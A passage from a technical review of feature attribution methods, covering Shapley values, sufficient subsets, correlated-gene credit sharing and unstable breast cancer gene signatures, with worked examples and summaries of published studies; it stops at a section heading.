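For DeepLIFT, the network computes *h* = max(0, 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) with a ReLU and outputs 1 − *h*. Between the reference and the actual input, the value entering the ReLU falls by 2, from 1 to −1, while *h* falls by 1, from 1 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier is 0.5. Each gene lowers the value entering the ReLU by 1, so DeepLIFT assigns it a 0.5 decrease in *h* and a 0.5 increase in the output.

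*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input. Here the gradient for each gene is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so each gene again gets 0.5.

The two minimal sufficient subsets are {x₁} and {x₂}. Reporting either one would correctly answer "what is enough?", but the reader would learn nothing about the other gene. More redundancy makes the attribution vector less sparse, while the minimal set stays at one gene. If 200 genes fed the same ceiling, all at 1, each would get a Shapley value of 0.005, and any single gene would still be sufficient.

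### Methods that do look for small sets

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for minimal subsets of features and call sparsity "imperative for greater interpretability". They define a sufficient input subset as a set of features that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold when all other features are replaced by their averages, but no longer does so if any feature is dropped from the set. Checking every subset would take far too long, so they work backwards from the full input.

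Suppose a model of three genes computes min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) × *x*₃, so that it needs gene 3 together with either of the other two. All three genes are at 1, the masked value is 0 and the threshold is 0.9. The search runs as follows:

1. Mask each gene in turn. Masking gene 3 brings the output to 0, but masking gene 1 or gene 2 leaves it at 1. The search removes one of the harmless genes, say gene 1.
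2. Repeat with the genes that remain. Masking either one now gives 0, so the search breaks the tie by removing gene 2, and then removes gene 3.
3. Restore the genes in reverse order until the output passes the threshold. Gene 3 alone gives 0. Genes 3 and 2 together give 1, so {2, 3} is the first sufficient subset.
4. Set those genes aside and search the rest. Gene 1 alone gives 0, so the search stops.

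The result omits gene 1, although {1, 3} would have worked equally well. The search misses {1, 3} because its subsets may not overlap, and {2, 3} already includes gene 3. The Shapley values in this example are 1/6 for gene 1, 1/6 for gene 2 and 2/3 for gene 3.

The search handles redundancy better when the alternatives share no features. For the two-gene model, it returns both {x₁} and {x₂}. More generally, Carter and colleagues show that if a model takes the maximum over several separate groups, each sufficient alone, the search finds every group. A full collection of sufficient subsets can therefore show redundancy that would be missed with a single subset.

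Their experiments also show that the top of an attribution ranking can be far from a minimal sufficient set, as one would expect of methods that don't aim for minimality. On a model that predicts ratings from beer reviews, they took the words ranked highest by integrated gradients or LIME, keeping as many as their own subsets contained. These lists often fell well short of the threshold. Lists extended until they reached it were significantly longer than the subsets found by the backward search.

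Small subsets can also be biologically meaningful. Carter and colleagues analysed 422 datasets on whether a particular transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA. Their subsets resembled the known binding motifs more closely than the other methods' selections did. But a motif is a short, compact pattern, unlike a signal spread over hundreds of genes.

Applying the search to expression data would also require a lot of computation. The tumour data of Bontonou and colleagues include 16,335 genes, so a single backward pass over one tumour would take about 133 million evaluations of the model without a faster approximation.

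Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use a stricter definition from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. In one of their examples, a model with four binary features outputs 0 for the input (0, 0, 1, 1). The abductive explanations are features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 4, so feature 4 is relevant and feature 3 is not. Yet under their Shapley formula, which weights all 16 possible inputs equally, feature 3 scores 0.083 and feature 4 scores 0.

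Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such mismatches can occur with any number of features beyond two or three, and conclude that Shapley values are an unsound basis for feature attribution. That conclusion depends on treating abductive explanations as the standard. Feature 3 does influence the function, whose average output is 0.375 over all inputs and 0.5 over those where feature 3 equals 1. Feature 4's Shapley value of zero is harder to defend, because its positive and negative contributions happen to cancel. The example confirms that Shapley values do not measure membership of a minimal sufficient set.

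Several other methods build in a preference for small sets:

- Anchors, from the researchers who developed LIME, looks for a short rule that keeps the prediction the same with high probability, such as 95%, when the other features vary.
- L2X, introduced in *Learning to Explain* (2018), trains a network to pick a fixed number of features for each input, choosing those that carry the most information about the model's output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that it also trains a substitute for the original model in the process, so its choices depend partly on how good the substitute is.
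- GNNExplainer applies to models of graphs, such as networks of interacting genes. It looks for a small part of the graph that preserves the prediction and penalises larger parts.
- LIME becomes a search for a short explanation when its user caps the number of features. In *Contrast Is All You Need* (2023), for example, a limit *K* sets how many words of a legal provision can appear in an explanation.

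In *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) score a set of features by the probability that altering it is both necessary and sufficient to change the prediction, then search for the set with the highest score. This should make the search less likely to select only one of two interchangeable genes, because in the two-gene model altering one gene changes nothing, whereas altering both turns the output off.

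### Sufficient but meaningless

A small sufficient set can be a faithful account of a model and still make no sense to a person. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the backward search to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They kept 5% of the pixels in each image, about 50 out of 1,024, and blanked out the rest. One network classified 92.5% of the images correctly, whether it was given the full images or the reduced ones. With a random 5% of the pixels, it did no better than chance. Four people identified 19.2% of 100 reduced images, compared with a human accuracy of about 94% on full images.

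On ImageNet, a larger collection, the sufficient pixels often lay outside the object. For some pictures of traffic lights they were in the sky.

New networks trained only on the 5% images were about as accurate as networks trained on full ones. Carter and colleagues take this as evidence that the pixels contain a real statistical signal, which generalises to new images from the same collection. This inference may be slightly too strong, because the search chooses pixels after seeing the first network's prediction, so their positions could reveal the category. But this would not explain why the original network, which had trained only on full images, remained so accurate on the 5% images.

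The subsets were also specific to the network that produced them. One network classified its own 5% images with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. Averaging several networks into an ensemble made the sufficient subsets larger. Carter and colleagues suggest that different networks rely on different signals and that an ensemble relies on several of them together.

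A minimal sufficient set of genes could be just as arbitrary, and this would be harder to notice. Anyone can see that 50 scattered pixels do not look like a ship, but most readers would find any list of 50 gene names plausible.

### How SHAP results become sparse

SHAP scores can be sparse because the model uses few genes. Under the dummy axiom, a gene that the model doesn't use, like most genes in Kursa's regularised forests, gets an interventional Shapley value of zero. Training determines which genes the model uses, before anyone computes an explanation.

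The choice of reference can also remove features, since a gene at its reference level scores zero. Chen, Lundberg and Lee showed that with an all-black reference image, dark pixels got little credit even where they were an important part of the object. Averaging over 1,000 training images as references gave those pixels much more credit. In a mortality model, comparing a 74-year-old man with the general population made his age and sex look important, but comparing him with other older men eliminated the effect of sex and reduced that of age. Single-cell data contain many zeros, so an all-zero reference would hide every case in which a gene's lack of expression was informative.

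The most direct source of sparsity is a software setting in Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any model by fitting the weighted regression described above to a sample of altered inputs. According to the SHAP documentation, the `l1_reg` option first uses a lasso to select features and then estimates scores for the selected ones. The default is now `num_features(10)`, which keeps ten features.

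This default dates from version 0.47.0, released in March 2025 (SHAP's *Release notes*, 2026). The entry for that version does not mention the change, so some users may have missed it. Under the previous default, "auto", the software used a statistical criterion to decide how many features to keep. It skipped this selection only if it had evaluated at least 20% of all possible subsets. With thousands of genes it could never come close to 20%, so older Kernel SHAP results on expression data also went through feature selection, but without a fixed limit of ten.

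With the current default, the scores for a prediction still add up to the difference between that prediction and the average one, so the selected features also get the credit for those that the lasso dropped. In the saturated model with 200 genes, each true Shapley value is 0.005. If Kernel SHAP keeps ten genes, their scores must average 0.1, which is 20 times too high, and the other 190 genes get zero. The output would look like strong evidence for a handful of important genes. To avoid this, a user has to change the setting or use a different algorithm.

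Kernel SHAP uses the lasso because it has little data for each score it estimates. By default, it evaluates the model 2*M* + 2,048 times for each prediction, or 34,718 times for 16,335 genes. That is barely two evaluations per score, so an unpenalised regression would be very noisy. Lundberg and Lee used the same kind of lasso in their original experiments and found that it improved accuracy for a given number of evaluations. One of their test models used all of its 10 features and another used 3 out of 100. Neither resembles a model in which hundreds of genes out of thousands each contribute a little. The penalty makes it possible to estimate the scores with fewer evaluations, but it conflicts with the theorem in the same paper, which requires Ω(*g*) = 0.

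A published figure may show only a few genes even when the scores are dense. SHAP's beeswarm plot, a common way to show scores across a dataset, displays the top features and sums the rest in one row, which users have been able to leave out since version 0.47.0. In a model that relies equally on 200 genes, a plot of the top 20 without that row would omit 90% of the credit.

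## How is credit divided among correlated genes?

A Shapley value depends on how the software fills in the genes it treats as unknown. The two common methods can give very different scores to a gene that closely tracks another. If the software chooses values without regard to the known genes, a gene that the model doesn't use gets no credit. Correlated genes share the credit if the software instead chooses values that fit the known genes. Sharing seems better suited to biology, but it lowers the score of every gene in a large group, sometimes so far that most of the group drops off a short list of top genes.

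### Two ways to fill in a missing gene

Let *S* be the set of known genes, with values x_S in the sample under study, and let *R* be the remaining genes. The interventional value function is

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

where the average runs over the values X_R that the remaining genes take in the whole dataset. In practice, the software splices this patient's known genes onto the remaining genes of other patients picked at random. The observational value function is

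v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

which averages only over values that the remaining genes take when the known genes are at x_S. Interventional values also go by the names "marginal" and "off-manifold", and observational values by "conditional" and "on-manifold". According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two coincide only when the features are independent.

Users of SHAP do not always know whether their software uses the observational or the interventional function. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational function but, because it was hard to compute, approximated it with the interventional one by assuming that features are independent. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for tree-based models, use the interventional function by default (*Semiparametric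 Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, 2026).

For a linear model, f(x) = b + Σ βᵢxᵢ, the interventional Shapley value of gene *i* is

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the gene's mean. Revealing the gene replaces its mean with its actual value and changes nothing else, so it adds the same amount whichever genes are already known. Correlations do not enter the formula.

Take two normally distributed genes with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, both at 1 in the sample. A lasso has kept gene 1 and dropped gene 2, so the model is f(x) = x₁. The interventional values are 1 and 0. For the observational values, the expected level of gene 1 in a patient whose gene 2 is at 1 is 0.9. The value function is therefore 0 with neither gene known, 1 with gene 1 known, 0.9 with gene 2 known, and 1 with both. Averaging over the two orders gives

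φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55

φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45

Gene 2 gets nearly half the credit for the output of a model that never uses it.

A model with an L2 penalty would tend to spread its weight over both genes, as in f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2. This changes the interventional values much more than the observational ones:

| Model | Interventional values (gene 1, gene 2) | Observational values (gene 1, gene 2) |
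|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The two models' predictions correlate at 0.97 across patients, so the models are nearly interchangeable. But the interventional scores depend heavily on which of two similar genes the fitting procedure happened to give more weight, which can change from one fit to the next.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right value function depends on the purpose of the explanation. Interventional values, which they call "true to the model", suit someone who wants to know what a particular model does, while observational values, which they call "true to the data", suit someone using the model to learn about the world. The team tested each claim with an experiment.

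In the biological experiment, Chen and colleagues used real RNA measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, but simulated the drug response. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined the response as the sum of those genes' expression plus noise, so they knew which genes were causal while the correlations among genes remained realistic. They trained a lasso, scored the genes in both ways, and ranked them by mean absolute score. At every cutoff in the ranking, the observational list contained more of the causal genes. A lasso can drop a causal gene in favour of a closely correlated one, and the dropped gene then gets credit only under the observational value.

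An elastic net can also spread credit among correlated genes. It adds an L2 penalty to the lasso's L1 penalty, so it tends to keep correlated genes together instead of selecting one of them. Interventional values recovered more causal genes from an elastic net than from a lasso, and did about as well as observational values applied to the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the observational values took six hours on a laptop. A biologist who is free to choose the model can therefore spread credit much faster by changing the model than by changing the value function.

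The other experiment favoured interventional values. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers on LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and, in that order, replaced up to ten of them with their averages. The predicted log odds of default fell much further under the interventional ranking, because some features near the top of the observational ranking merely correlated with the ones the model used.

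The loan result follows almost directly from the formula. In a linear model, setting a feature to its mean changes the output by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's interventional value, so ranking features by that value is close to optimal on this test. The leukaemia result was less predictable, because the credit that correlation spreads among genes could have gone mostly to non-causal ones. But the simulated response was linear, and the 40 causal genes were chosen at random, so they did not form a co-regulated group like the one in the argument against short lists.

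Theory also supports calling observational values true to the data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that if a model predicts as well as possible, its observational value function is the probability of the outcome given the known features. The scores then describe how informative each feature is, whatever the model's internal form. To check this, they predicted whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These averages agreed with the observational values of a single forest trained on all ten features.

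### Credit for genes the model never uses

Janzing and colleagues consider observational values the wrong tool for explaining a model. In their example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ takes two binary features that are always equal. When both are 1, each gets an observational value of 0.25, although x₂ has no effect on the output.

They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers fed into a program. In a patient, two genes may share a regulator, so observing one tells us something about the other. In the program, we can change one number and leave the rest alone, and changing x₂ does not affect the output. We can therefore find out what a model does with an input by intervening on the program. The interventional function captures this effect without requiring any knowledge of how the genes affect each other in the body.

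Chen and colleagues showed the same effect in health survey data from 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of features to explain, it received observational credit and the other features' scores fell. An observational score thus depends partly on which other features the analyst includes in the explanation.

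*Null importance* (2026) argues that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the value function. If a lasso has dropped a gene, for example, an interventional value of zero means only that the lasso doesn't use the gene, not that the gene is unrelated to the disease.

Investigators sometimes need a method that credits features the model does not use. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex dropped to zero, which would suggest that any bias had gone. But the observational values hardly changed, because the network could still get the same information from other features.

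### Inputs that no patient could have

Interventional values have a different weakness. They are computed by mixing expression values from two patients, which can produce combinations that never occur in real tissue, such as a pathway with half its genes very active and the other half silent. The training data contain nothing like these combinations, so the model's output for them may be meaningless, but it still affects the scores.

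Frye and colleagues tested interventional and observational explanations on simulated data that resemble a gene program. Each of 10,000 data points had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden binary variable, much as 20 genes might follow one regulator. In 1% of the points, the first five features followed the opposite value. An algorithm for finding unusual points detected these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give its five highest scores to the five features that broke the pattern. Interventional explanations failed to do so for a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Observational explanations failed far less often. Interventional explanations splice together values from different data points, which created new outliers, so their scores partly reflected the detector's response to these artificial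 points.

In this simulation, Frye and colleagues could sample from the exact distributions because they had written them. Nobody has that advantage with gene expression.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap, which keeps the interventional approach but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs. Blöbaum and Minorics had helped make the case for interventional values four years earlier. With Taufiq, they still argue that observational values depend too much on the input distribution, but they now accept that interventional explanations are sensitive to how a model behaves on inputs it will never receive.

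### The price of conditioning

Observational values require an estimate of how any set of missing genes is distributed given any set of known ones. Chen and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that all the genes together follow a normal distribution. Even then, 1,000 genes have 500,500 variances and covariances to estimate, and many expression datasets have only a few hundred samples.

Methods differ widely in speed. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) timed dozens of estimators on a simulated task with 250 predictions to explain, and they took from about three seconds to two hours. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) reports methods that cover every subset of features in minutes or less. But the number of subsets doubles with each added feature and passes a million at 20,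 so covering them all is infeasible for thousands of genes. Measures of uncertainty are also scarce. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* found that two existing packages supplied no confidence intervals with proven coverage for observational importance, and it develops a method to compute them.

Conditioning can also create associations, even with perfect estimates. Suppose a gene's measured level depends on both a disease and the laboratory batch, which are unrelated. The batch alone doesn't help predict the disease, but it does once the gene's level is known, because it accounts for part of that level. The batch can then receive credit as if it were related to the disease. *cc-Shapley* (2026) warns that such credit is easy to misinterpret and proposes intervening on the other features instead of conditioning on their observed values.

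### Dilution

When correlated genes share credit, each gene's score shrinks as the group grows, so members of an important group can rank below a less important gene. Suppose ten perfectly correlated genes have a joint effect of 1 on a prediction, and an eleventh, independent gene has an effect of 0.2. If the ten share their credit equally, each scores 0.1. The independent gene then ranks above all ten, although the group has five times its effect. A top-five list would contain the independent gene and four arbitrary members of the group.

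This fall in scores is called dilution. Each gene in a group of *m* interchangeable genes with joint effect *E* scores lower than an independent gene with effect *e* once *m* exceeds *E*/*e*, which takes only six genes in this example.

Observational values split the group's credit among all ten genes, whichever of them the model uses. Interventional values do so only if the model spreads its weight across them, as a ridge regression or elastic net would. For a lasso that kept one of the ten, the interventional scores would be 1 for that gene, 0.2 for the independent gene and 0 for the other nine, even though those nine carry the same signal as the first. When the credit is split, all ten genes get some, but each ranks below the independent gene, whose signal is weaker. The group's total credit is 1 either way, so a score for the whole group would rank it above the independent gene.

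Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, give an example in which extra measurements reverse a ranking. An outcome occurs if feature 1 is present together with at least one of features 2 and 3. Their Shapley values divide the information that the features provide about the outcome, rather than a single prediction. Feature 1 scores 0.65, and features 2 and 3 score 0.15 each. When three exact copies of feature 1 are added, feature 1 and its copies score 0.15 each, while features 2 and 3 rise to 0.18 each. A scientist who suspects a mechanism, and so measures many proteins that respond to it, would push all of those proteins down the ranking.

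### Scoring a gene by its largest contribution

Catav and colleagues designed a score for scientists who want to understand a disease, and who therefore regard two genes with the same information as equally important. It replaces the Shapley average with a maximum:

I(i) = max_S [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *v*(*S*) is the predictive power of the best model that uses only the features in *S*. They call the score marginal contribution feature importance, or MCI, and derive it from three axioms:

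- A feature's score must be at least as large as what it adds when all the other features are present.
- Removing other features must never raise a feature's score.
- The scores must be the smallest that satisfy the other two axioms.

Adding a copy of a gene cannot lower any gene's MCI score, because the maximum can always come from a subset that leaves the copy out. In the example with three features, the scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 both before and after the duplication. In the dilution example, each of the ten correlated genes would score 1 and the independent gene 0.2. The drawback is that the scores no longer add up to the genes' combined effect, so an MCI score cannot be read as a share of the credit. Those eleven scores would total 10.2, although the combined effect is 1.2.

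Catav and colleagues tested MCI on expression data from 571 patients with four subtypes of breast cancer, using 50 genes, some with a known link to the disease. They scored each ranking by how near the top the known genes appeared, with 1 as a perfect score. For the top three genes, MCI scored 1.00 and Shapley values 0.77. For the top ten, the scores were 0.77 and 0.73, and for the top 20 they were equal. When they added three copies of the top-ranked gene, that gene fell in the Shapley ranking and the third gene moved into first place, while the top of the MCI ranking stayed the same.

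MCI did better than Shapley values, but scoring each gene on its own worked as well as MCI at every list length except 20. MCI should do better than single-gene scores when genes are informative only in combination, but Catav and colleagues suspect that this dataset contains few such genes.

Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, found a more serious fault in MCI. In the same set of 50 genes, they shuffled the values of the 40 with no known link to breast cancer, which destroyed any real association. Over 200 runs on random subsets of the patients, MCI still gave each of the 40 a median score above zero. MCI takes a maximum, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be positive even when the true contribution is zero. MCI is also slow. In one hour it could score 19 features exactly, or 130 with a simplifying assumption.

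Their alternative first removes from all the other features whatever depends on the gene, then measures how much the gene adds to what is left, so it needs only a few models per gene. When it used linear regression for the removal step, it correctly gave 39 of the 40 shuffled genes a median score of zero and could score about 4,000 features in an hour. Its scores varied much more from run to run than MCI's.

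Neither method is meant to exclude passengers. Janssen and colleagues argue that any gene statistically associated with the outcome should get credit. They see no basis for crediting gene X when it affects gene Z and Z affects the disease, but not when Z affects both X and the disease, because observational data cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Separating the signals first

*Disentangled Feature Importance* removes the correlations before it scores anything. Du and colleagues proceed in three steps:

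1. Convert the correlated features into the same number of independent ones, called latent features. The conversion uses optimal transport, a technique that turns one distribution into another with as little movement as possible.
2. Score each latent feature by how much the prediction still varies when all the other latent features are fixed.
3. Pass these scores back to the original features, according to the square of how strongly each original feature changes with each latent one.

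Leave-one-out methods give identical features zero credit. To avoid this, one approach uses a single latent feature to represent the signal that two identical features share, and gives both original features full credit for it.

Whether duplicates really escape dilution depends on the conversion in step 1. For normally distributed features, Du and colleagues derive an explicit formula, in which a matrix square root of the correlations links original and latent features. Applied to the earlier model f(x) = x₁, with correlation ρ between the two genes, it gives

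φ₁ = 1 − ρ²/2 and φ₂ = ρ²/2

At a correlation of 0.9, the scores are 0.595 and 0.405, close to the observational Shapley values. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 0.5. With ten such genes, each score would approach 0.1 because this conversion keeps the total fixed, so credit would again be diluted. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on the chosen conversion and recommend reporting it. A user who expects every co-regulated gene to receive full credit would need to check that the chosen conversion gives it.

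In their simulations, the outcome was 5x₁ plus noise, and a second feature, x₂, had no effect of its own but was correlated with x₁. At a correlation of 0.8, the leave-one-out score of x₁ shrank, while both the new method and Shapley values gave x₁ most of the credit and x₂ some. When the outcome depended on the cosines of both features, Shapley values substantially underestimated the importance of both, whereas the new method's scores added up to close to the variance they were meant to explain.

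They also analysed 611 HIV samples with 832 features, in 14 groups, to explain resistance to the antibody VRC01. Thirty features were statistically significant. The highest-scoring groups described the site where the antibody binds, other positions that vary with that site, and nearby sugar attachments. These groups were correlated, and other researchers had previously identified the binding site and the sugars as important. This agreement supports the biological findings, but it cannot show that the method divided the credit correctly, because nobody knows the correct division. Du and colleagues caution that the conversion is hard to estimate when there are many features and few samples, as is usual with bulk expression data.

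### Putting causes before effects

Asymmetric Shapley values use only the feature orderings in which a known cause is added before its effect, so the cause gets credit for the information the two share.

This affects the transcription factor A′ that a minimal list omits in favour of its downstream gene A. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.9, both have the value 1, and the model uses only A. The symmetric observational values are 0.55 for A and 0.45 for A′. If A′ must join first, it gets 0.9 and A gets 0.1. But this reversal comes entirely from the assumed direction of regulation. If the researcher wrongly assumed that A regulates A′, A would get 1 and A′ would get 0.

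van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply the idea to genes and disease stage. Adding gene expression to a clinical model often improves its predictions very little, which can make genes look irrelevant. They suggest that much of the genes' influence may instead pass through the stage of the disease, which the clinical model already includes.

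The data came from 845 patients with colorectal cancer, 253 of whom had an event such as a relapse. The model was a random forest that used the 500 most variable genes, two summaries derived from gene expression, tumour stage, age, gender and the side of the tumour. The measure of accuracy was the C-index, the proportion of pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order, for which guessing scores 0.5. The full model scored 0.754 on 169 patients kept aside for testing. A model refitted without any of the genetic information scored 0.731, only 0.023 lower.

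Shapley values divide the 0.254 by which the full model beats guessing:

| Feature | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| All genetic information | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, gender and tumour side | 0.033 | 0.019 |

Genes account for about half of the improvement over guessing in the symmetric version and about two-thirds in the asymmetric one. Two other models showed a similar shift, and using all 21,292 genes instead of 500 made little difference.

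Most of the increase went to the two summaries, a standard molecular subtype and a prediction of tumour stage from the genes. Their combined share rose from 0.053 to 0.091, while that of the 500 expression values rose only from 0.076 to 0.082. Because van de Wiel and colleagues scored the 500 genes as one group, the analysis supports the claim that gene expression matters but does not identify which genes matter.

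They warn against giving asymmetric values a causal interpretation without further assumptions. *cc-Shapley* reports that earlier causal variants of Shapley values, including the asymmetric one, can behave inconsistently when one feature acts through another, as genes are assumed to act through tumour stage here. Asymmetric values are also hard to apply to individual genes, because although researchers can reasonably assume that gene expression precedes tumour stage, for most pairs of co-regulated genes they do not know which, if either, controls the other.

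## How many different gene lists can explain the same outcome?

Even if a method divides credit fairly within one model, researchers must still choose which model to explain. When many genes carry the same information, models that rely on different genes can predict an outcome about equally well, and each gives a different list of important genes. For some outcomes, almost any large enough set of genes is enough to predict them.

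### Breast cancer signatures

In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes whose expression predicted whether a breast tumour would spread within five years. Other groups published lists of this kind, but the lists barely overlapped. For example, a longer list of 231 genes from van 't Veer's study shared only 17 genes with another group's list of 456.

The groups had used different patients, instruments and statistics, any of which could explain the mismatch. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, ruled these out by applying one method to one dataset, van 't Veer's measurements of 96 patients. They ranked 5,852 genes by their correlation with outcome in 77 of the patients and built a classifier from the top 70. Then they built more classifiers from genes 71 to 140, 141 to 210, and so on. Seven of these predicted outcome as well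 as the first classifier, including one built from genes 701 to 770.

Only 19 patients were left for testing, so one mistake changes the error rate by five percentage points and "as well" is a loose standard. But when Ein-Dor and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,000 random divisions of the patients, at least one lower group matched or beat the top 70 genes in more than 70% of the divisions.

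The top 70 genes also depended on which patients were in the training set. Any two training sets of 77 patients had at least 58 in common, yet their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When the team drew patients with replacement, to imitate independent studies, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

Ein-Dor and colleagues trace this to three properties of the data. Many genes correlate with outcome (1,234, allowing 10% false positives), their correlations differ little, and each correlation varies from one group of patients to the next. The genes that van 't Veer's team selected had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. With 77 patients, the typical error in each correlation was about 0.1, enough to change much of the ranking.

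The fluctuation in gene lists comes from sampling error, not redundancy, so larger studies would reduce it. In *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list* (2006), Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated that two breast cancer lists would typically overlap by half only if each study had several thousand patients. Even then, lower-ranked genes would be informative.

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, first tested three signatures unrelated to cancer: the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the position of skin cells on the body, and social defeat in mice. All three were significantly associated with survival in 295 breast cancer patients. They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the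 47 were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Over 90% of the random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

The explanation is mostly cell division. Fast-dividing tumours tend to be more dangerous, and dividing cells express thousands of genes differently. Venet and colleagues built an index of division from the 1% of genes that most closely follow PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells, across 36 normal tissues. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated with this index. Adjusting for it removed most of the link between the signatures and survival, although a few signatures remained strongly associated. Shuffling the index among patients before the adjustment left the link intact, so the adjustment procedure alone did not cause the loss. Deleting known cell-division genes from a signature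 did not remove the division signal, because so many other genes also correlate with division.

A random set of 100 genes therefore works as 100 noisy readings of one variable, so a short list's success is weak evidence about the particular genes on it. Complete lists are not much better. In this cohort, 17% of all genes were associated with survival after correction for multiple testing, and a biologist would learn from a list of them mostly that fast-dividing tumours are dangerous.

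Lists with few genes in common can still involve the same pathways. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (2008) compared the 70-gene signature with one derived from wound healing. The two signatures shared two genes but 142 enriched gene sets from the cancer literature, far more than expected by chance. A common signal such as cell division could explain much of this overlap.

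### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how many different models can have similar accuracy. He called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A related term, underspecification, describes a training procedure that can reach many equally good solutions, where arbitrary factors such as the random seed determine which one it reaches. Researchers have reported similar ambiguity in circuits recovered from neural networks.

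Correlation between genes is enough to produce the effect. Take two genes with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the outcome be their average plus noise of variance 1. A model puts weight *w* on the first gene and 1 − *w* on the second. Its expected squared error is

1 + 2(1 − ρ)(w − ½)²

At a correlation of 0.9, the best model splits the weight equally and has an error of 1, while a model that ignores one gene has an error of 1.05. If 5% more error is acceptable, there are no grounds for preferring one division of the weight to another. At a correlation of 0.99, ignoring a gene raises the error by only 0.5%, which is too little to detect with a small test set.

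### Tumour classifiers that disagree

In *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling* (2024), Bontonou, Haget and colleagues extended their earlier tumour study to five datasets and several kinds of model. They scored genes with integrated gradients, except in XGBoost, a decision-tree model with its own importance measure. In one task, models distinguished breast tumours from healthy breast tissue using 14,373 genes. The team then masked genes, starting with the lowest-ranked in each model, to estimate how many the trained model needed to keep its predictions.

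| Model | Balanced accuracy | Genes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 99.7% | about 70 |
| Neural network | 99.4% | about 1,400 |
| Graph neural network | 99.1% | about 2,700 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 99.2% | about 3,600 |

The accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other, but the number of genes needed varied fifty-fold. XGBoost reached 98.3% accuracy with only 22 genes. The top-ranked genes often differed too, most of all between the trained models and statistical tests for differences in expression.

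Bontonou and colleagues also retrained the models on selected genes. The ten highest-ranked genes were enough for full accuracy in every model except the graph network, which needed 100. But the 100 lowest-ranked genes were also enough. About 90% of all genes differed significantly between tumour and healthy tissue, so even the lowest-ranked ones were informative.

This task may exaggerate the redundancy. Some of the healthy samples came from a different project than the tumours, and differences in handling could have made irrelevant genes look informative. Classifying breast tumours into five subtypes avoids that problem because all the samples came from one project. This second task was harder. Accuracies were between 87% and 92%, and the models needed about 500 top genes to reach their highest accuracy. Even so, the gap between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked genes was small.

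The neural network did better when retrained on a small set of genes chosen using a statistical test than on one chosen using its own attributions. Bontonou and colleagues suggest that the network reached nearly perfect accuracy so early in training that it never needed the most informative genes.

### How a tuning choice changes the list

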